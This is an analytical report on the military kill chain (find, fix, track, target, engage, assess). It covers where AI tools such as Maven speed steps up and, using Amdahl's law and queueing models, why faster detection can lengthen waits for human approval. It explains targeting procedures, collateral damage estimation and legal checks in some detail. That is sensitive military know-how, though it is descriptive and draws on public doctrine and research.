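# Which Steps of the Military Kill Chain AI Speeds Up

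## The six steps of a strike and the checks inside them

A kill chain is the sequence of steps by which armed forces find a target, attack it and check the result. The US military counts six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, or F2T2EA for short. Artificial intelligence is now used in several of them, most visibly in the first, where software searches images for vehicles and buildings. Whether software that finds targets in seconds makes the strike come sooner depends on how much of the total time the search used to take, and on what people must do in later steps before anyone may fire.

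Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 feared AI targeting might already be outpacing the people who are supposed to verify it. Judging that concern requires knowing where in the kill chain verification happens.

The six-step phrase grew out of a prediction by General Ronald Fogleman, then Air Force Chief of Staff. He said in October 1996 that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would be possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" were added later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). The steps are now official doctrine, set out for all the services in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) and for air campaigns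 in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (November 2021). The Air Force reissued its text on 1 May 2026, and the changes include new requirements on mitigating civilian harm, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026).

### One missile launcher, from detection to damage report

The example in this section is a truck that carries a ballistic missile. Its crew hides it in a shed, and one night they drive it toward a clearing where they can fire. The truck is not on any target list for that day. Most of the people who will deal with it work in an air operations center, the headquarters that plans and runs an air campaign. The job titles below come from *Improving the Kill Chain for Prosecution of Time Sensitive Targets*, in which Lo and Au modeled the work of such a center for Australia's defence research organisation.

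In the first step, "find", the launcher shows up as a moving dot on a surveillance aircraft's radar. Analysts have already worked out where launchers are likely to operate, and commanders have set priorities for the search. The dot fits the description of an expected target, so an alert goes to the dynamic targeting officer, who coordinates everything that follows. At this point the dot is only a potential target. The center's staff can discard it, keep watching it, pass it to the people planning a later day's strikes, or enter it on the no-strike list, the register of objects that forces may not attack.

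To "fix" the launcher, the dynamic targeting officer asks the senior intelligence duty officer for positive identification (PID), which is the judgment, to a required degree of certainty, that an object or person is a lawful target. The intelligence officer's cell points more sensors at the truck, perhaps including a drone borrowed from another task. Because a timber lorry can look much the same on radar, analysts study what the object looks like and what signals it gives off. This step produces the identification, a location accurate enough for an attack, and an estimate of how long the truck will stay exposed, all of which pass to the next step.

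Somebody then has to keep the truck in view. If the drone loses it under trees, the staff must fix it again and may have to find it again. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's scheme, "track" lasts until the attackers know what effect the strike had, so it continues through the remaining steps. A slow decision later in the chain therefore delays the strike and ties up a sensor.

"Target" is the step in which the staff choose a means of attack and get permission to use it. They first validate the launcher by confirming that hitting it would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders on when and how force may be used. They look for an aircraft already in flight that has a suitable weapon. Specialists measure the launcher's coordinates precisely enough for a guided bomb (mensuration) and carry out a collateral damage estimation (CDE), the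 formal procedure for predicting harm to civilians and civilian objects. A military lawyer advises the commander on whether the strike is lawful. The proposed strike then goes to the chief of combat operations or someone more senior, depending on who holds engagement authority, the power to approve a strike.

After approval, the chain moves to "engage". The dynamic targeting officer and a command-and-control duty officer draft a fifteen-line brief for the pilot, who confirms having received and understood it. The U.S. Air Force also has its people confirm again at this point that the target is hostile. This second confirmation matters because the truck may since have stopped beside a house, or the drone may have picked up a different truck after a gap in its coverage. The pilot releases the weapon only after these confirmations.

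In the "assess" step, sensors observe the target after the strike. A battle damage assessment (BDA) estimates what the strike did to its target. The initial BDA establishes whether the weapon hit and gives a rough idea of the damage. Commanders generally do not order another attack based on the initial BDA, although a confirmed miss can justify one.

The sequence can be much shorter when one platform performs several steps. An armed drone can detect, identify, follow and hit the launcher, then film the result, and both doctrines allow abbreviated coordination in such cases. The steps can also overlap, with one officer looking for an available aircraft while analysts are still debating what the truck is. When they do, adding up the durations of the six steps overstates the total time.

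### Why several checks sit inside "target"

Staff identify the target during "fix" and check its identity again during "engage". Validation, the damage estimate and approval all happen during "target", when the main legal questions must also be settled. These checks share one step partly because time is short. When planners have days to prepare a strike, they validate the target and get it approved in separate stages, with meetings in between. There is no time for that with the launcher, so the staff on duty must do the same work in a single step. The U.S. Air Force states explicitly that the two kinds of targeting differ in timing but not in substance.

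The checks also depend on one another, which makes their order hard to rearrange. Nobody can finish a damage estimate before choosing a weapon, because a large bomb and a small missile aimed at the same truck threaten different numbers of people nearby. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for an estimate for each type of weapon under consideration. The commander needs that estimate to apply the principle of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. If the expected harm exceeds limits set for the theater, the case goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President for a decision. If the only aircraft within reach carries a different bomb, the staff have to redo the estimate and perhaps get approval again.

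Legal advice is harder to assign to one moment. According to a U.S. Air Force doctrine summary (2025), the service's lawyers work within the divisions of the air operations center and advise during both planning and execution. A lawyer may have helped draft the rules of engagement weeks before the launcher left its shed. On the night of the strike, a lawyer might answer one narrow question, or several difficult ones if the truck parks next to a clinic. The commander makes the decision in every case.

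The overall commander can delegate engagement authority to the air commander, who can delegate it further, for instance to the chief of combat operations. The U.S. Air Force recommends giving it to whichever command post has the best information and can talk directly to the crews. For certain sensitive targets, though, the authority stays with someone above the overall commander in the theater.

Both doctrines warn that "target" can take a long time, and the Air Force calls it potentially the lengthiest step. Besides review by lawyers and generals, it includes finding an aircraft with enough fuel, checking the weather, weighing the threat from air defenses and keeping friendly forces clear of the strike. A long "target" step could therefore reflect a shortage of aircraft just as easily as slow human judgment.

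### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

Attacking the launcher is dynamic targeting, which means attacking targets that appear, or that the staff confirm, too late for the planned schedule. Deliberate targeting means attacking targets that planners developed and commanders approved in advance. For air forces, the dividing line is the air tasking order, which assigns aircraft to missions for a given period, normally 24 hours.

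Detailed planning for each order generally starts 72 hours before that period begins. Lo and Au instead describe a three-day cycle, with two days of planning and one of execution. The planned cycle takes about three days by either count, and a new one starts daily, so the U.S. Air Force usually has five orders in progress at once: one under assessment, one in execution, one in production and two at earlier stages of planning.

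Deliberate and dynamic targeting differ in when the information arrives and how much time remains to use it. The U.S. Air Force says it is a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with buildings and dynamic targeting with vehicles, as people tend to do. If intelligence officers know where a launcher is parked at night, planners can put it into an order as they would a bridge. A bridge can also become an urgent target if enemy troops reach it earlier than expected.

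The six steps also apply to planned targets, but during the strike they mainly confirm that earlier decisions still hold, that the target is where the planners thought it was, and that attacking it still makes sense. The aircrew normally already has the authority to engage. Finding a planned target an hour sooner may change nothing, because the aircraft takes off at the time set in the order, whereas the launcher on the road may be open to attack for only an hour.

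The U.S. Air Force acknowledges that speeding up a strike has drawbacks. A hurried staff gives less thought to fuze settings and the direction of attack, and may have to use a poorly suited weapon. Both raise the risk of failure and of collateral damage. Crews may also fly with less protection because there was too little time to arrange jamming aircraft and other support.

### The Scuds of 1991 and "single-digit minutes"

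American interest in shortening the chain owes much to a failure in the 1991 Gulf War. US aircraft hit fixed targets with great success but struggled against Iraq's mobile launchers for Scud ballistic missiles, whose crews drove out, fired and left, a tactic known as "shoot and scoot". *Compressing the Kill Chain* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2003) says that locating a launcher took longer than the Iraqis needed to fire and get away. On that account, the problem was in the "find" and "fix" steps. Faster approval would have helped little, because US forces seldom had a located launcher to strike.

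By the Kosovo war of 1999, the process could be much faster. Commanders could redirect a U-2 spy plane in flight, and its images went to California for analysis and then to an operations center in Vicenza, Italy. Staff there decided whether to strike and passed the data to aircraft already circling near the target. At best, this took about 12 minutes. General John Jumper, head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, told a symposium in February 2000 that the goal should be "single-digit minutes".

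The two accounts time different parts of a strike. In the 2000 account, Jumper's clock ran from the order to scan an area until bombs hit the target. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Sensor to Shooter* (2002), it ran from when a sensor spotted the target until a shooter locked on to it, with a goal of ten minutes or less. The second measure leaves out the search before the sighting and the weapon's flight to the target. The same attack could therefore meet the later goal and miss the earlier one, so a claim that a kill chain has shrunk can depend on which steps were timed.

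The 2002 article also describes a strike in Afghanistan that took 19 minutes. Taliban troops and tanks had gathered on a ridge. A forward air controller, a specialist who directs aircraft onto targets from close by, measured their position and sent the coordinates to the command center, and a B-52 bomber attacked them. The controller could see the tanks well enough to identify them and had the authority to approve strikes on that kind of target in that area. Two checks that can delay a strike, identifying the target and authorizing the attack, were therefore nearly complete before the 19 minutes began. In Kosovo, by contrast, more than a dozen nations had a vote on what to bomb, and approval of a fixed target took an average of 14 days, a delay that better sensors would not have fixed.

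### Where AI enters the chain

Three kinds of AI are relevant at different steps. Image recognition is used first in "find" and "fix". This software has learned from many examples to label objects in pictures or detect changes between them. This is part of what the military calls exploitation, turning raw sensor data into usable information. The same techniques can help follow a vehicle from one video frame to the next during "track", or compare pictures from before and after a strike during "assess".

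Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive explainer, describes a fictional attack built from technology that Airwars says advanced militaries already use. Algorithms scan satellite images of a town and flag twelve sites with unusual activity. One is a disused community center where unmarked trucks are coming and going. The flag is a reason to look more closely. Identification and the checks under "target" still have to establish whether the trucks belong to an army and whether anyone may lawfully attack them.

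Decision-support systems are used mainly in the "target" step. They gather data, propose options and pass on requests, while people still formally make the decision. For the launcher, the software might list the aircraft within reach, rank them by arrival time and how well their weapons suit the target, and send the chosen option to the commander for approval. In 2000, Jumper described a similar program that would work out which forces and weapons to use and then prompt the planner, "Do you want to do this or not?" Jumper also wanted automation to answer political leaders' questions about collateral damage, so the idea of using software to support the checks predates current systems.

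The main US example today is the Maven Smart System, built on Palantir software. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the military's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data. Developers are also working on tools to address civilian harm. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes an approach in which software gives a trained targeting officer better data and the officer still makes the decision.

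Staff can use language models, the technology behind chatbots, wherever they read or write. At "find" and "fix", a model can condense intelligence reports. At "target", it could draft the summary that accompanies a request for approval, and at "assess", the first version of the damage report. It could also draft the pilot's fifteen-line brief at "engage", though a wrong coordinate there would be much more serious than poor wording.

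## Delay, throughput and the step that sets the pace

Latency is the time between two stated points in the kill chain for one target, for example from a radar's first detection of a missile launcher to the bomb's impact. Throughput is the number of targets that pass through the chain per hour or day. A "fast" kill chain can mean either, and a change may improve one without changing the other. A headquarters that doubles its staff of imagery analysts may strike twice as many targets a day without striking any sooner after detection.

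Latency consists of handling time, when people or machines are working on a case, and waiting time, when the case is waiting for someone to take it up. A request for approval that needs ten minutes of a general's attention might take an hour to come back because the general is dealing with other requests. In a log that records only when the request went out and when the answer arrived, this looks like an hour of deliberation. The distinction matters for the claim that human judgment sets the pace of a strike, because a slow decision and a long queue need different remedies.

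The binding constraint is the step where an improvement would most raise the performance of the whole chain. It is not necessarily the step that takes longest, and the step that limits latency may differ from the one that limits throughput.

### One speed-up, three percentages

Suppose a strike on the launcher takes an hour, from a sensor's first image of it until the bomb hits. Suppose also that image-recognition software then makes detection and exploitation ten times faster, and nothing else changes. All the figures are invented.

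| Step | Minutes before | Minutes after |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and exploitation | 20 | 2 |
| Identification | 5 | 5 |
| Weapon choice and damage estimate | 5 | 5 |
| Approval, including the wait | 20 | 20 |
| Flight to the target | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 42 |

The bomb now hits 18 minutes sooner, a cut of 30 percent, but a claimed reduction cannot be interpreted without knowing when the timing starts and stops. A company selling the software could truthfully advertise a cut of 90 percent by timing only the work from image to labeled object. An officer who timed only the interval from the analysts' identification of the launcher to approval would find no improvement, because that interval lasts 25 minutes with or without the software.

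Military doctrine offers some natural start and end points for measuring a delay. The joint manual *JP 3-60* (2018) lists what each step must produce, such as a positive identification from "fix" and a decision to approve the attack from "target". Readers need to know which two of these events a claim of "minutes instead of hours" refers to before they can check it or compare it with other claims.

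The choice of endpoint can also make a goal impossible to meet. In the invented case, the flight alone takes ten minutes, so if the time were measured until impact, the staff would miss Jumper's "single-digit minutes" even if they did their own work instantly. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the drive for speed was a factor in the decision to arm Predator drones with Hellfire missiles. A drone that carries its own weapon doesn't need a second aircraft to fly in.

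The measured time leaves out work finished before the clock starts, as it did for the 19-minute strike in Afghanistan. *JP 3-60* advises commanders to do as much coordination and decision-making as possible before an urgent target appears.

### What Amdahl's law implies

The 42 minutes follow from a rule named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who was interested in how much a computation gains when only part of it runs faster:

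S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improved part took, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole becomes. Detection and exploitation took 20 of the 60 minutes and became 10 times faster, so p is 1/3 and s is 10. The formula gives S = 1/(2/3 + 1/30) = 1/0.7, or about 1.43, which reduces the 60 minutes to 42.

Making the search more than ten times faster would save little time. As s grows without limit, S approaches 1/(1 − p), here 1.5, so a strike with an instantaneous search would still take 40 minutes, two minutes less than with the tenfold speed-up. Detection and approval originally mattered equally for latency, but after the tenfold speed-up, approval makes up almost half of the total and is the binding constraint. Halving approval time would save ten minutes.

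The formula gives a large speedup from AI when finding the target takes most of the total time. In the hunt for Iraq's Scud launchers in 1991, finding a launcher was the hard part. Suppose the search takes five hours and everything after it still takes 40 minutes. Software that searches ten times faster then cuts the total from 340 minutes to 70, almost a fivefold speedup. The benefit of faster detection therefore depends on p, which has to be measured and will differ between a launcher hidden in a shed and a headquarters at a known address.

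Amdahl's law, as applied here, assumes that the steps happen one after another, but the U.S. Air Force advises its staffs to perform them simultaneously where they can. If officers choose a weapon while analysts identify the truck, two five-minute jobs overlap and the original hour becomes 55 minutes. Making only one of those jobs instantaneous then saves no more time, because the other still takes five minutes.

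The formula also assumes that speeding up one step does not change the others, which is doubtful when the faster step sends work to people who are already busy.

### A queue in front of one approver

Suppose a single officer approves strikes and spends an average of ten minutes on each request. Requests arrive at random, handling times vary at random around the average, and the officer takes requests in order of arrival. Queueing theorists call this arrangement M/M/1. Each M stands for "memoryless" and the 1 for a single server. Arrivals are memoryless if the time since the last request doesn't affect how likely the next one is to come this minute.

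The average time from request to answer is W = 1/(μ − λ), where μ is the number of cases the officer could handle per hour and λ is the number that arrive per hour. At ten minutes a case, μ is 6. With three arrivals an hour, W is a third of an hour, which is the 20 minutes for approval in the table. Half of that time is waiting and half is handling.

If the software finds five cases an hour instead of three, W becomes 60 minutes, 50 of them spent waiting. The chain then takes 2 + 5 + 5 + 60 + 10 = 82 minutes on average, 22 minutes longer than before anyone installed the software.

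The officer still spends ten minutes on each case on average, but is now busy five-sixths of the time instead of half. Idle minutes early in a shift do not shorten the wait when three requests arrive together later. In this model, the average wait equals the average handling time multiplied by ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of time the officer is busy. The multiplier is 1 at 50 percent, 5 at 83 percent and 9 at 90 percent. If six or more requests an hour keep coming, the backlog keeps growing and the average wait never stabilizes.

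Throughput has still risen, from three strikes an hour to five. A commander targeting ammunition depots may accept a longer delay in return, because depots stay in place. Delay matters more for launchers, which can be hit only while they are exposed. Suppose that each launcher stays exposed for exactly an hour after the first image, and that every step except approval takes a fixed time. Without the software, weapons would hit an average of 1.9 launchers an hour in time. With the software, they would hit about 2.6 at three cases an hour but only 2.3 at five, even though the officer would be approving more strikes.

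A longer queue also ties up more sensors. By Little's law, the average number of cases in progress equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each case takes. In the original chain, sensors must watch each launcher for 40 minutes after detection, so three detections an hour keep an average of two launchers under watch. With five detections an hour and 80 minutes each, the average rises to between six and seven. A headquarters short of drones would start to lose track of some launchers.

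The result depends heavily on the rise from three cases an hour to five. If the software only finds the same launchers sooner, arrivals stay at three an hour and the strike takes 42 minutes. The example also assumes that the officer has no other duties, that nobody withdraws a stale request, that no other step has a queue, and that the rates hold long enough for the averages to settle. The delay also depends on how much approval times vary. If every approval took exactly ten minutes, with five requests an hour still arriving at random, waiting and approval together would average 35 minutes and the whole chain 57.

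Other arrangements of the same work give very different results at five cases an hour:

| Arrangement | Approval with wait (minutes) | Whole chain (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| One officer, ten minutes a case | 60 | 82 |
| Two officers sharing one queue | 12 | 34 |
| One officer, eight minutes a case | 24 | 46 |
| One officer, urgent cases first: urgent fifth | 20 | 42 |
| One officer, urgent cases first: the rest | 70 | 92 |

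A second officer nearly eliminates the wait, because both are rarely busy at once. This assumes that the commander will delegate engagement authority to two people and that they will apply the same standard. With only one officer, prioritization shifts waiting from urgent cases to the others without reducing the average. If one case in five is urgent and is taken as soon as the officer finishes the current case, urgent cases are decided in 20 minutes, the others take 70, and the average remains 60.

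Cutting the average handling time by two minutes saves 36 minutes per strike, twice the 18 minutes saved by making detection ten times faster. The saving is the same whether those two minutes come from a clearer case file or a less careful look at it.

### Testing new tools on a simulated center

In *Time Sensitive/Dynamic Targeting Analysis Techniques and Results*, Newman, Sokoly and colleagues (2005) applied this kind of reasoning to a US air operations center. They worked for SRA International, a contractor that had been modeling dynamic targeting for Air Force headquarters since 2002. They worried that the Air Force was adding technology to its centers without considering how each piece affected the whole process.

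The researchers used Extend, a simulation package originally designed for manufacturing. To learn what the staff did, they read Air Force procedures, interviewed veterans of the campaigns in Afghanistan and Iraq, and visited command centers in Korea and the United States. They then built a baseline model and a second one that differed only by including the new tool, ran both on equivalent input, and compared the times. For each desk, they recorded how long tasks waited, how long staff worked on them, and how busy the staff were.

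Newman and colleagues say they measure the time from identifying a target to approving the engagement, although their description of the results also includes releasing orders. In a sample chart, the fastest case takes 8.12 minutes, the average 19.56 and the slowest 29.40. These times exclude the search beforehand and the flight afterwards, so the average is not evidence that a center could hit a launcher within 20 minutes of first seeing it.

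Another chart gives the times, in minutes, at a single desk, the attack position:

| | Minimum | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting in the queue | 0.66 | 3.20 | 9.26 |
| Handling | 3.87 | 5.35 | 6.92 |
| Total | 3.87 | 6.07 | 14.21 |

The average wait and the average handling time add up to more than the average total, probably because the queue figures cover only the tasks that had to wait. If so, fewer than a quarter of the tasks waited, but the longest wait exceeded the longest handling time. Handling times varied by about three minutes, while total times varied by more than ten. Someone who saw only the totals might mistake time in the queue for slow decisions by the officer at this desk.

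The Air Force also asked SRA to predict what several new tools would contribute to a large experiment in 2004. The strongest was Network Centric Collaborative Targeting (NCCT), which let sensors on different aircraft cue one another automatically and combined their data on the same target. Its predicted gain over the baseline ranged from 18.2 to 83.3 percent, depending on the scenario. Newman and colleagues do not give the minutes behind these percentages. If they are reductions in time, the process would be six times faster at the upper end. By Amdahl's law, assuming no queues, that is possible only if the work NCCT sped up had taken at least five-sixths of the original time. The wide range of gains suggests that this share varied a great deal between scenarios.

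GRIDLOCK automated the measurement of target coordinates (mensuration). It matched a new image to a reference image with known coordinates, so a specialist could get several aim points in seconds with a few mouse clicks. The predicted gain was 19 to 69 percent, for fixed points on the ground and weapons that need exact coordinates. Where the tool applied, Newman and colleagues also expected a fourfold increase in throughput. A specialist who finishes in a quarter of the time can take on four times as many targets, but each strike still has to go through all the other steps, so throughput can improve more than latency.

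The gains from separate tools were not additive. A tool for detecting the jamming of satellite links had a predicted gain of 52 percent alone and 65.4 to 77.8 percent together with NCCT and GRIDLOCK. The other tools could also reduce the number of targets that needed GRIDLOCK's coordinates. Project Suter III, which included ways of attacking without bombs or missiles, had a predicted gain of 7 to 26 percent. Newman and colleagues attributed its advantage partly to avoiding in-depth identification and damage estimates in many cases. Some of the predicted speed therefore came from using attacks that needed less checking.

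These are predictions from a model that SRA validated mainly by consulting its Air Force customers and using it in practice. The model also covers only a small part of a campaign. Newman and colleagues report that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the air component treated 842 missions as time-sensitive or dynamic, while staff nominated about 30,000 targets in all.

Their general warning, which doesn't depend on precise data, is that a new system may perform superbly at its own task yet produce no net gain, or may improve one part of the process while making another worse. They call this "moving the bottleneck", and the invented queue is an example. The organizational, procedural and human side of targeting still gets far less attention, according to *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the British defense think tank RUSI.

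### Queues without an overworked commander

*Multi-Scale Modeling of the Air Operations Center*, by Mathieu, Melhuish and colleagues, measures a much longer interval, from a target's appearance to its prosecution. The model, built largely at the non-profit research organization MITRE, represents a center with 421 staff over two 12-hour shifts. The simulated center responds to events from a scenario of the first day of the Gulf War, including missile launches, radar signals from air defenses and downed pilots. The average response took 4.33 hours on the first simulated day, which had 50 events, and 5.40 hours on the second, which had 51. By the eighth day the simulated enemy was much weaker, and the average response took 2.34 hours with 31 events.

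Even the shortest of these averages is about seven times the 20 minutes in SRA's sample. The longer times do not prove that one center was slower than the other, because the two models use different data, workloads and ways of measuring time.

Even the busiest person in the MITRE model, who coordinated airspace, was occupied for only about 65 percent of the first day, yet tasks still queued when events came close together. This is consistent with the formula for a single officer, which gives an average wait of almost twice the handling time at 65 percent. A large staff also has delays because a task that needs several people or pieces of information cannot begin until all of them are available. In a 2004 experiment, decision-makers voted through a web page, which removed one point where the process had to wait for everyone. Priorities also caused delays in the model, because a downed pilot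 preempted all other work.

The six busiest jobs in the model include some that involve getting a mission approved, which are busy 55 and 62 percent of the time, but the military lawyer's job is not among the six. The staffing figures come from a 2001 study and the procedures mostly date from 2001 to 2003, so this ranking may not hold for a present-day center.

In Lo and Au's model, the bottleneck is the dynamic targeting officer, who coordinates the response to every urgent target. One person fills each role. Lo and Au sent 25 targets through the model at intervals ranging from 90 minutes down to five, and averaged ten runs at each interval. The center kept up when targets arrived at least 30 minutes apart. At 30-minute intervals the dynamic targeting officer was fully occupied, and faster arrivals only lengthened the backlog. The senior intelligence duty officer, who obtains the identification,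 also had a heavy workload.

Appointing a second commander to approve strikes would do little to speed up this center, because requests would still have to wait for the coordinator. Lo and Au suggest having several people share the coordinator's work. They state that the timings and probabilities in the published model are fictitious, so the limit of one target every 30 minutes does not describe a real center. However, the sequence of tasks comes from published procedures, and it sends every target through the same officer, who will limit the pace if each case takes long enough and nobody else can help.

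### Is "target" the longest step?

Lo and Au write that "target" is often the lengthiest step, citing US Air Force doctrine. Current doctrine says only that it can be the lengthiest. *Air Force Doctrine Document (AFDD) 3-60, Targeting*, apparently the text they relied on, already used that wording, so "often" seems to be their own word.

The doctrine gives no duration and no indication of how often "target" takes longest. Even proof that it does would not show that approval in particular causes the delay, because the step includes many other tasks. GRIDLOCK addressed one of these, the coordinates, and the busiest person in MITRE's model was handling another, the airspace.

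Lo and Au also compare SRA's average of 20 minutes with a 2008 account by Molan in which dynamic targeting took about an hour. They do not say when either measurement starts, though SRA's starts at identification. If Molan's started at first detection or ran until impact, both figures could describe the same process.

Time-stamped records from real operations would be better evidence of how long each step takes than doctrine is. By 2005 SRA had received logs from the software that US staff used to coordinate strikes in Iraq, and it planned to use the recorded times in its model. Lo and Au report that related work analyzed data from a real operations center, but that work is classified.

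## Finding and locating targets: sensors, imagery and data

The invented one-hour strike was timed from a sensor's first image of the launcher, so somebody had already pointed a sensor at the right clearing. A real search starts earlier and can lose time at four steps. Staff have to get a sensor assigned to the area, which the military calls tasking. The sensor has to come within view of the place, which for a satellite means waiting for its next pass. The data then have to reach someone who can use them. Finally, an analyst or a program has to work out what the image shows, which is called exploitation.

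Image recognition shortens exploitation, the work of interpreting collected imagery. Software can also help with tasking and moving data, but it cannot put another drone in the air or make a satellite pass overhead sooner.

### Waiting for a sensor

An officer who wants a drone over a wood usually has to take it from another task and wait for it to arrive. A drone 60 kilometers away that flies at 180 kilometers an hour takes 20 minutes to get there, even if the staff approve the request instantly.

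Ukrainian forces use commercial satellites that can photograph the same area up to 15 times a day, according to Censor.NET's *Ukraine is able to locate and destroy targets more quickly in war*, a summary of a New York Times report. At that rate, evenly spaced passes would be 96 minutes apart. A launcher that drove into a clearing at a random time would be there for an average of 48 minutes before a satellite photographed it. If it left after an hour, it would have a three-in-eight chance of not being photographed.

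The true wait is probably longer, because ordinary cameras need daylight. If all 15 passes fell within 12 hours of light, the average wait over the whole day would exceed three hours. Even with evenly spaced passes, cloud that blocked half the pictures at random would triple the average wait to 144 minutes, and real cloud tends to linger for several passes in a row. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, but their images take more skill to read.

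Vantor, an American company that operates some of these satellites, is testing tools meant to cut the time between tasking a satellite and delivering the data to less than 15 minutes, according to ISS Tracker's *Ukrainian forces test direct-to-device satellite imagery for frontline troops*. With 15 evenly spaced passes a day, a satellite would arrive within 15 minutes for only about one request in six. Better software can remove the delays before and after a pass, but to meet the goal for most requests, Vantor would also need far more satellites than its current ten.

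Automatic tasking does not depend on recent AI, either: NCCT, from the 2004 experiment, already automated some of it.

### Getting the picture to the people who need it

A year before the New York Times report, satellite images could take several days to reach Ukrainian front-line troops, partly because they passed through several levels of command. They now usually take a few hours, but can arrive in as little as 15 minutes. In some cases the troops operate the satellites themselves.

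One of the old delays was a central review in Kyiv, which could hold up intelligence for hours or even days, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet. Vantor's images now bypass that review and go straight to soldiers' devices. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reports that the technology cut the time to locate and strike a target by almost 90 percent, from weeks to hours. The percentage and the "weeks to hours" description do not quite match, since a 90 percent cut would reduce two weeks to about a day and a half. The percentage comes from the companies supplying the technology and from people who took part in the missions.

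In the Ukrainian system, AI alerts soldiers to unusual activity, but nobody has published a separate figure for the time those alerts save. The review took days, so cutting it could save a great deal of time even without image recognition, but cutting it also removes a check.

Networks can also delay data. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist, gave an example in an interview published by the public broadcaster KVCR (2026). Her book *Project Maven* is a history of the Pentagon program that began applying AI to drone video in 2017 and later produced the Maven Smart System. When US forces began using the system to support Ukraine in early 2022, they often faced eight-second delays. The data was crossing the Atlantic as many as four times, and some of it was lost on the way.

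Distance explains little of that delay. Light in a fiber-optic cable covers 7,000 kilometers in about 35 milliseconds, so four crossings take less than a fifth of a second. An eight-second delay requires dozens of these four-crossing trips for each screen, or overloaded links, and engineers can fix both. Eight seconds is also a small part of a strike that takes many minutes, unless an operator has to wait that long after every click.

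A delay in getting an image matters more when the target can move. Suppose a truck drives away at 40 kilometers an hour just after a satellite photographs it. If the image arrives 15 minutes later, the truck could be anywhere in a circle of about 310 square kilometers. After three hours, the circle covers 45,000 square kilometers, roughly the area of Estonia. Roads narrow the search, but the area still grows with the square of the delay. A weapons depot will still be where the image shows it. Depots and logistics hubs are prominent among the targets that Ukraine now strikes with the help of faster imagery.

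### From raw frame to labeled object

Before Maven, operators searched imagery frame by frame for objects that might appear for only a moment (Al-Monitor, 2026). In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a podcast conversation with a former Pentagon official, Manson gave the example of five people who watched drone video all day and still missed a lot.

Analysts sometimes examined as little as 4 percent of the video that drones collected, Manson said in The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026). Nobody analyzed the rest, so there is no analysis time to measure for it. A program that scans all the footage can find targets that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. A comparison of strike times before and after Maven would miss that gain because it can include only targets that somebody found.

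Satellites also produce more imagery than analysts can review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar Technologies, whose imagery business is now Vantor, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's imagery from the company's satellites, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Taken literally, about 31,000 analysts would have to work every day to keep up. If software could safely set aside 99 percent of the imagery, reviewing the rest would still take about 310 analysts.

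The Maxar figure is one executive's estimate, and the company has an interest in selling ways to analyze its images. The 85 years refers to the time one analyst would need to look through images of the whole planet, not the time it would take to notice a particular truck. A military team hunting for launchers would start with the places where launchers are likely to be.

Recognition software analyzes one still image at a time, including each frame of a video. It draws a box around each object it detects and adds a label, such as "truck", and a score for how strongly the pixels match that label. The software hides boxes that score below a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold shows operators more of the real trucks, but also more rocks and sheds mislabeled as trucks. The Maven Smart System displays potential targets in yellow boxes, and analysts remain responsible for reviewing and validating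 the labels.

The first version of the software that the Maven team took to Somalia, in 2017, shows how much depends on the display. The software assessed each frame separately, so it detected an object in one frame and missed it in the next, which made the boxes marking objects flicker. At 30 frames a second, a detector that recognizes a truck 80 percent of the time misses it in about six frames every second. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software also marked everything it could recognize, and the analysts soon stopped using it. A specialist in drone video then worked alongside them and helped adjust the software. One decision was whether to mark a person with a box or a colored blob, since a blob might cover a weapon on the person's shoulder.

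The clearest comparison of human and software speed comes from Manson's book, as described in the review *Point, click, destroy* (2026). As US forces were about to launch a drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later tested Maven on the same video, the software detected the shepherd in less than a second. That is at least a fortyfold speedup, but for one task on a single recording in which everyone already knew there was someone to find. Detection at that speed would have given the team a reason to hold fire about 39 seconds earlier.

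Checking the software's detections takes up some of the time that the software saves. Suppose it scans a large area in a minute and draws 1,000 boxes around possible targets. An analyst who spends five seconds on each box needs 83 minutes to check them all, and a launcher placed at random in the queue waits about 42 minutes on average. Sorting the boxes by score or location moves likely targets forward. The total time saved depends heavily on how often the software is wrong, because a false box takes about as much attention to check as a real one.

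Preparing the algorithms also takes time that would not appear in a strike log. The algorithms that US forces brought to the war in Ukraine had been trained on images of the Middle East and Afghanistan, and they could not reliably recognize tanks in snow. The team collected new satellite images of Russian equipment and had companies in the United States retrain the software, sometimes overnight. A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labeled images. Until the new version worked, analysts mostly had to search by eye. The same delay can recur when an enemy's equipment or surroundings differ from those in the training images.

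### What joining the data saves

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, thinks searching pictures was a smaller problem than getting the data together. In a March 2026 interview that CSIS quotes, he said analysts used to spend about 3 percent of their time analyzing data and 97 percent gathering it.

If that is right, then by Amdahl's law, making the analysis instantaneous would have shortened the work by only 3 percent, while gathering the data ten times faster would have made the whole job almost eight times faster. But Cukor was speaking loosely, and about a problem that the program had set out to solve. The percentages also describe how analysts spent their days, rather than how long a strike took. An analyst might gather data all morning before a launcher appears, and most of that work would not delay the strike.

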